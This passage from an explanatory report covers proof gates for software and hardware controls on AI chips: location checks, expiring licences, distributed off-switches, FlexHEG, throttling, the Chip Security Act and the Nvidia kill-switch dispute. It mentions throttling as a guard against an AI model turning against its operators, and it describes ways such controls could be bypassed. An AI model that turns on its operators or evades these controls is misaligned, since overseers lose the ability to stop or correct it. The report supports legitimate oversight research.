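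The eBPF verifier has to work out why a program is safe, so it needs far more code than a checker that only reads a finished proof. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one such checker with about 300 lines. Small checkers can fail too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Lean, a widely used language for computer-checked proofs, had a soundness bug in 2026, a flaw that could let a checker accept a false proof. Programmers have written Lean's checker several times in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. A device could hold two or three versions and run only programs whose proofs they all accept.

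### What proofs cost

Yang feared that only rich companies could afford proofs, and in 2012 he had reason to. The best-known example of a proved program was seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work per line of code. At that rate, proving a hobbyist's 1,000-line radio program would have taken about 500 working days. Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could do such work.

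AI has since made proofs much cheaper to write. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27 percent of the problems in Lean and 82 percent in Dafny, a language whose tools do much of the proving automatically. In April 2026, *Just Type It in Isabelle!* reported an AI-written proof of 2,071 lines that cost 140 dollars. At that price per line, a proof as long as seL4's would cost about 13,500 dollars, though long proofs are harder to write than short ones.

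Some claims overstate how much the cost of formalizing proofs has fallen. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's 166-page mathematical proof, estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize it in Lean. OpenAI's system took 17 hours, and the post concluded that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude. But it compared hours of human work with hours on a very large number of computers. A reader estimated the computing bill at one or two million dollars, roughly the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time, which would mean the cost fell about thirteenfold.

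The work most relevant to a proof gate came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, used Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs covered compiled code, the form in which a device receives a program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they established that 239 entry points would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* notes that the proofs applied only to programs that do one thing at a time, in a simplified model of Linux. Claude also repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions, which would make updates much less burdensome.

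When proofs are easy to produce, getting the theorems right matters more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, though they work for a company that helps customers write specifications. A project to put economics papers into Lean gives their claim some support. By July 2026 it had produced nearly a million lines covering 24 papers, but *EconCSLib* (2026) reports that people hadn't yet done the laborious work of checking that the Lean statements matched the papers.

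A proof gate avoids part of this problem, because the theorem is fixed in the device and an AI can't substitute an easier one. But anyone with the same AI tools could search for programs that satisfy the theorem and still do harm, such as the radio program that jams the neighbours.

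## Licences, tracking and off-switches in AI chips

Under the most detailed proposals for AI chips, a chip would report its location or stop working when its authorisation ran out. This would require only signatures, random numbers and a counter, not proofs. Nearly every part comes from systems that studios, console makers and PC companies had already built.

### How five designs would work

A location check is a form of remote attestation that times the chip's reply. A trusted server sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the signed reply after 4 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore,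 so a chip there couldn't reply in less than 17 milliseconds. An owner can't make a chip seem nearer than it is, because delaying the reply only makes it seem farther away.

Signals take indirect routes through cables, so a chip that is where its owner says it is may also reply slowly, and the operator would need servers in many places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, cites an estimate that this would take several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could still fake the chip's location by putting the key in another device near the right server. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that the method would show roughly which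 country a chip is in, and that American export officials currently have no idea which chips to investigate.

Expiring licences combine the signature check in a game console with the time limit on a music subscriber's downloaded songs. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, a licence is a short signed message that grants one chip a number of clock cycles. The chip checks that the licence is meant for it, that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then adds the cycles to its allowance, counts down as it works and stops at zero. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

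The chip has to record which licences it has used, or its owner could reuse the same one indefinitely. It can do this by burning tiny fuses, but Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare ones. If each licence used up one of 100 fuses, eight-day licences would last a little over two years. To cover five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, and a smuggled chip could work for up to 18 days on its last licence.

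The 2025 design for off-switches, also by Petrie, spreads the check across the chip, much as Denuvo spread its checks through a game's code. Each of thousands of small circuits controls an essential function such as adding numbers or routing data. The circuit generates a random number, waits for a licence signed for that number, and stops its part of the chip when the use allowed by the licence runs out. Petrie made the circuits turn off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip that is offline in an unknown place. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a percent of the transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

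Denuvo's scattered checks failed when pirates found a way to give all of them the right answers at once. Doing that to Petrie's circuits would require the regulator's signing key, which is not on the chip. But the regulator would have to sign many licences. In one calculation Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and two licences a day per circuit, which requires 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The allowances also return to zero when the power goes off, so after a power cut a data centre would need new licences for every circuit before it could restart.

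Petrie also sketches circuits that would still work if somebody broke the signature method. Each would hold 10,000 secret bits, and a licence would have to state 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would typically have to guess 25 of the next 50. Trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations of 25 bits at one guess a second would take more than a year.

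Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious device called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). Ansari describes a separate "guarantee processor" sealed into a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, so that all instructions and data pass through it. Its firmware could count calculations, record hashes of the training data and apply rules that governments agreed on later, perhaps including a proof gate. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its keys or burn out fuses to disable the chip permanently. The closest precedent is IBM's 4758, the armoured computer on a card. A single sealed box is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but one successful attack defeats it. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

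*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing a chip instead of stopping it, mainly to guard against an AI model that turns against its operators. In a simulation of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the researchers cut the main shared cache, a store of recently used data, to an eighth of its size. The model then read prompts 80 percent more slowly but wrote replies at almost normal speed. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond mainly slowed the replies instead. A task slowed by 80 percent takes five times as long, which would give the operators time to investigate.

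Ma and Forzani's switch restricts access to memory, as Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining did. Nvidia's cards had to recognise mining, but Ma and Forzani leave open how to detect a misbehaving model. Their switch could respond to a detector on the chip or to a signed command from outside. They assume that nobody can alter the chip itself.

### What exists and what is on paper

Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness from published papers, without building or testing anything, and took the more cautious view where the papers disagreed. "Near-term" in the table means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Needs research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

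| Design | Older system it resembles | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Remote attestation | Near-term in software; needs research in tamper-resistant hardware | Tracking software at Google and Nvidia |
| Expiring licences | Signed console games, music subscriptions | Near-term using existing security features; needs research to withstand states | Signed firmware and attestation on the H100 |
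| Distributed off-switches | Denuvo's scattered checks | Needs research | A design |
| Flexible guarantees | IBM's 4758 | Needs research | A design |
| Selective throttling | Nvidia's mining limit | Not rated | Simulations |

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a rough version of the firmware licence in three months. Only the manufacturer can sign firmware for its chips, though, so outside researchers can't build one for the H100. No manufacturer has announced one. Intel already sells something similar for commercial reasons. Under its On Demand scheme, customers pay to unlock features of processors they have bought.

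Nvidia designed the security features of its current chips for customers who share a cloud. These features don't protect the processor from physical attack, according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Ansari quotes.

### The case for and the case against

Export controls restrict who may buy a chip but do little once the buyer has it. A letter to Nvidia from the Senate Banking Committee cites the indictment of three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, on charges of conspiring to send about $510 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. If such chips needed licences to run, they would stop working soon after the regulator noticed they were missing.

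Petrie suggests that licences could also let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules now exclude, because the government could refuse the next licence if it changed its mind. A licence that counts clock cycles doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, and owners of offline chips could apply for one by e-mail.

This privacy also means that the rule can't distinguish one use from another, so a clock-cycle licence treats weather forecasts and weapons design alike. A location check has a larger gap, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, and those chips would correctly report that they are in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department dealt with this on 17 November 2026 by restricting shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Location checks might have been less restrictive, but they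 wouldn't have stopped the renting.

Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could regulate AI through computing power, considers the approach particularly important. But Ansari quotes him and two co-authors as writing that intrusive measures "risk infringing on civil liberties", and reports their concern that central control of computing power could entrench existing inequalities of power. Other researchers cited by Ansari fear that corrupt or oppressive officials would misuse a register of chips. Anderson had the same worry about whoever ran the trusted computing servers.

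The sharpest objection is to control by a single country. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a device that lets the United States switch them off, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can't shut down a reactor remotely. The FlexHEG proposal would let several governments share control of the licences. If all of them had to sign, any one could stop the chips by refusing. If three out of five were enough, it would take three refusals to stop the chips, but three governments could also license a use that the other two thought dangerous. Ansari considers shared control speculative, partly because nobody has settled what happens when a government doesn't answer.

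Even a well-meaning regulator would be a single point of failure. Someone who stole the signing keys could unlock every chip, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie suggests dividing the keys among several organisations, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping backups in several countries. In case a connection fails, he suggests licences that last for days and, as a last resort, carrying new ones to the data centre on a storage device.

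Manufacturers add that buyers will go elsewhere. In Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, trade groups argue that mandatory tracking would give Chinese companies more of the world market. In the opinion article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Tiahrt (2026) offers satellites as a precedent. Congress tightened satellite export rules in 1998, and foreign buyers turned to suppliers who advertised satellites free of American parts.

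The satellite example shows that buyers will avoid a supplier whose government interferes, but those buyers could switch because European companies already made good satellites. Opinions differ on how close Chinese chips are to being a comparable alternative. Ansari cites one assessment that China's manufacturing is generations behind in key areas and another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. The 1998 rules also restricted the sale itself, whereas a location check leaves an honest buyer free to use the chip.

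### The Chip Security Act and the kill-switch dispute

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told Reuters that he wanted a law requiring AI chips to show that they were where their export licences allowed, and preventing chips without a proper licence from starting. Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, but that preventing chips from starting would be more complicated. The Chip Security Act, introduced that month with Foster among its sponsors, covered only location.

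China's government reacted to the bill before Congress acted on it. That summer its internet regulator summoned Nvidia and demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* describes the alleged back door as a way to shut the chips down remotely. Nvidia denied the accusation, but any American law requiring such a feature would make that denial untrue.

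Nvidia answered in August with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, states that Nvidia's chips do not and should not contain kill switches. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Reber also rejects a comparison with the feature that lets people erase a lost phone, because the phone's user controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

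Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency had designed it so that the police could still listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each keep half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. The chip began each call by sending a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could record the block, collect the two halves and decrypt the conversation. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call if this block was missing or invalid.

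In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, noticed that the Clipper chip used a check of only 16 bits to validate the block of data that gave police access to a call. A random block had one chance in 65,536 of passing, so a computer could find one that passed in less than an hour on average. Callers could then use the government's encryption without giving the police a way in. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

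The Clipper chip supports only part of Nvidia's argument. Blaze's attack let owners escape the rule that the chip was supposed to enforce but didn't expose them to hackers, so it should worry a regulator more than a customer. Nvidia's warning about a central weakness fits the key escrow better, because anyone who stole the stored keys could have listened to private calls. A thief could use a regulator's licensing key to unlock smuggled chips, but not to decrypt anything. Nvidia also objects to controls that work without the owner's knowledge, but the main proposals are public and include warning the owner when a licence is about to expire. Nvidia's parking-brake objection still applies, because an owner who knows about a control still can't override it.

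In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a program for monitoring chips in data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the program could show which country a chip was in but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling. Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

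Foster gave a different account in November 2026. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. The claim therefore relies on the memory of Foster, who sponsors the bill, but Nvidia's own product makes it plausible.

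The Act would let chip makers meet the requirement in several ways, including inspections of buyers' sites, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review considered signals the hardest method to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them the cheapest. None of the methods would disable a smuggled chip. Foster said he would propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring anyone running advanced processors to have an operating licence and each chip to verify it before connecting. That would revive the half of his 2025 plan that the Act left out.

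On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia said the program already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The program only reports, so Nvidia had not accepted a kill switch. But in 2025 it had defended monitoring software as optional, and it now required these customers to use it.

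The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By 3 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add the Act to the annual defence bill along with two other chip measures, according to unnamed people quoted in the article. The leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act had a good chance of becoming law.

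### Who owns the machines now

Buyers' revolts against restrictions on home computers and games consoles are a weaker precedent for AI chips, because the buyers are different. Millions of people owned the earlier devices, and most had no lawyers or lobbyists, whereas a few large companies and governments buy most advanced AI chips. Privacy groups boycotted the Pentium III over its serial number, but a cloud company with 10,000 chips already keeps a list of them, and Petrie thinks such companies can easily handle the reporting. Levy also expected large employers to adopt Palladium first.

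Large buyers and sellers can lobby Congress to stop a rule before any device exists, whereas customers who leave bad reviews on Amazon can object only after a product is on sale. In 2025, according to Eastland, Nvidia led the lobbying that removed an earlier chip measure from the defence bill.

The lesson about copying also applies less to AI chips, since breaking the lock on one chip frees only that chip. Revocation should work better too, because a chip with an expiring licence would need renewals from the regulator to keep working. Location checks don't have this advantage, since a smuggled chip keeps computing even if it stops responding to the server.

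Physical attack is a more serious problem for AI chips than it was for the first Xbox, which a student could break with cheap equipment. Ansari divides the possible attackers into companies trying to get around a rule, well-funded private groups, and states. Companies would mostly look for flaws in firmware, which manufacturers know how to defend against. Private groups could buy equipment that disturbs a chip's power supply or measures its electrical activity to extract secrets. States have laboratories that can edit individual circuits.

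Ansari doubts that even a state would edit thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a back door inserted during manufacture, because it would affect every chip produced. Ansari's standard for success is therefore that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. That is reasonable for countries that have signed a treaty and admit inspectors, but it doesn't help with chips smuggled into a country without such inspections.

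Germany's government objected that trusted computing could give foreigners control of its computers, and this has become the strongest objection to similar controls on AI chips. Anderson imagined a button that would turn off China's PCs. If AI chips needed expiring licences, an American president could turn off China's chips by not renewing them. China's regulator questioned Nvidia about a kill switch although the bill in Congress didn't require one, so American assurances about how such a power would be used are unlikely to satisfy it.

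Devices already sold are a problem for controls on AI chips, as they were for controls on DVD players and 3D printers. Petrie's firmware could in principle be installed on existing chips, and he suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. That would influence a cloud company that buys every year but not a smuggler. Tamper-resistant hardware would have to wait for new chips. An estimate that Ansari cites is 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before the new chips are common enough. If work had started at the end of 2026, that point would come between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034, and until then the older chips would go on working without a licence.
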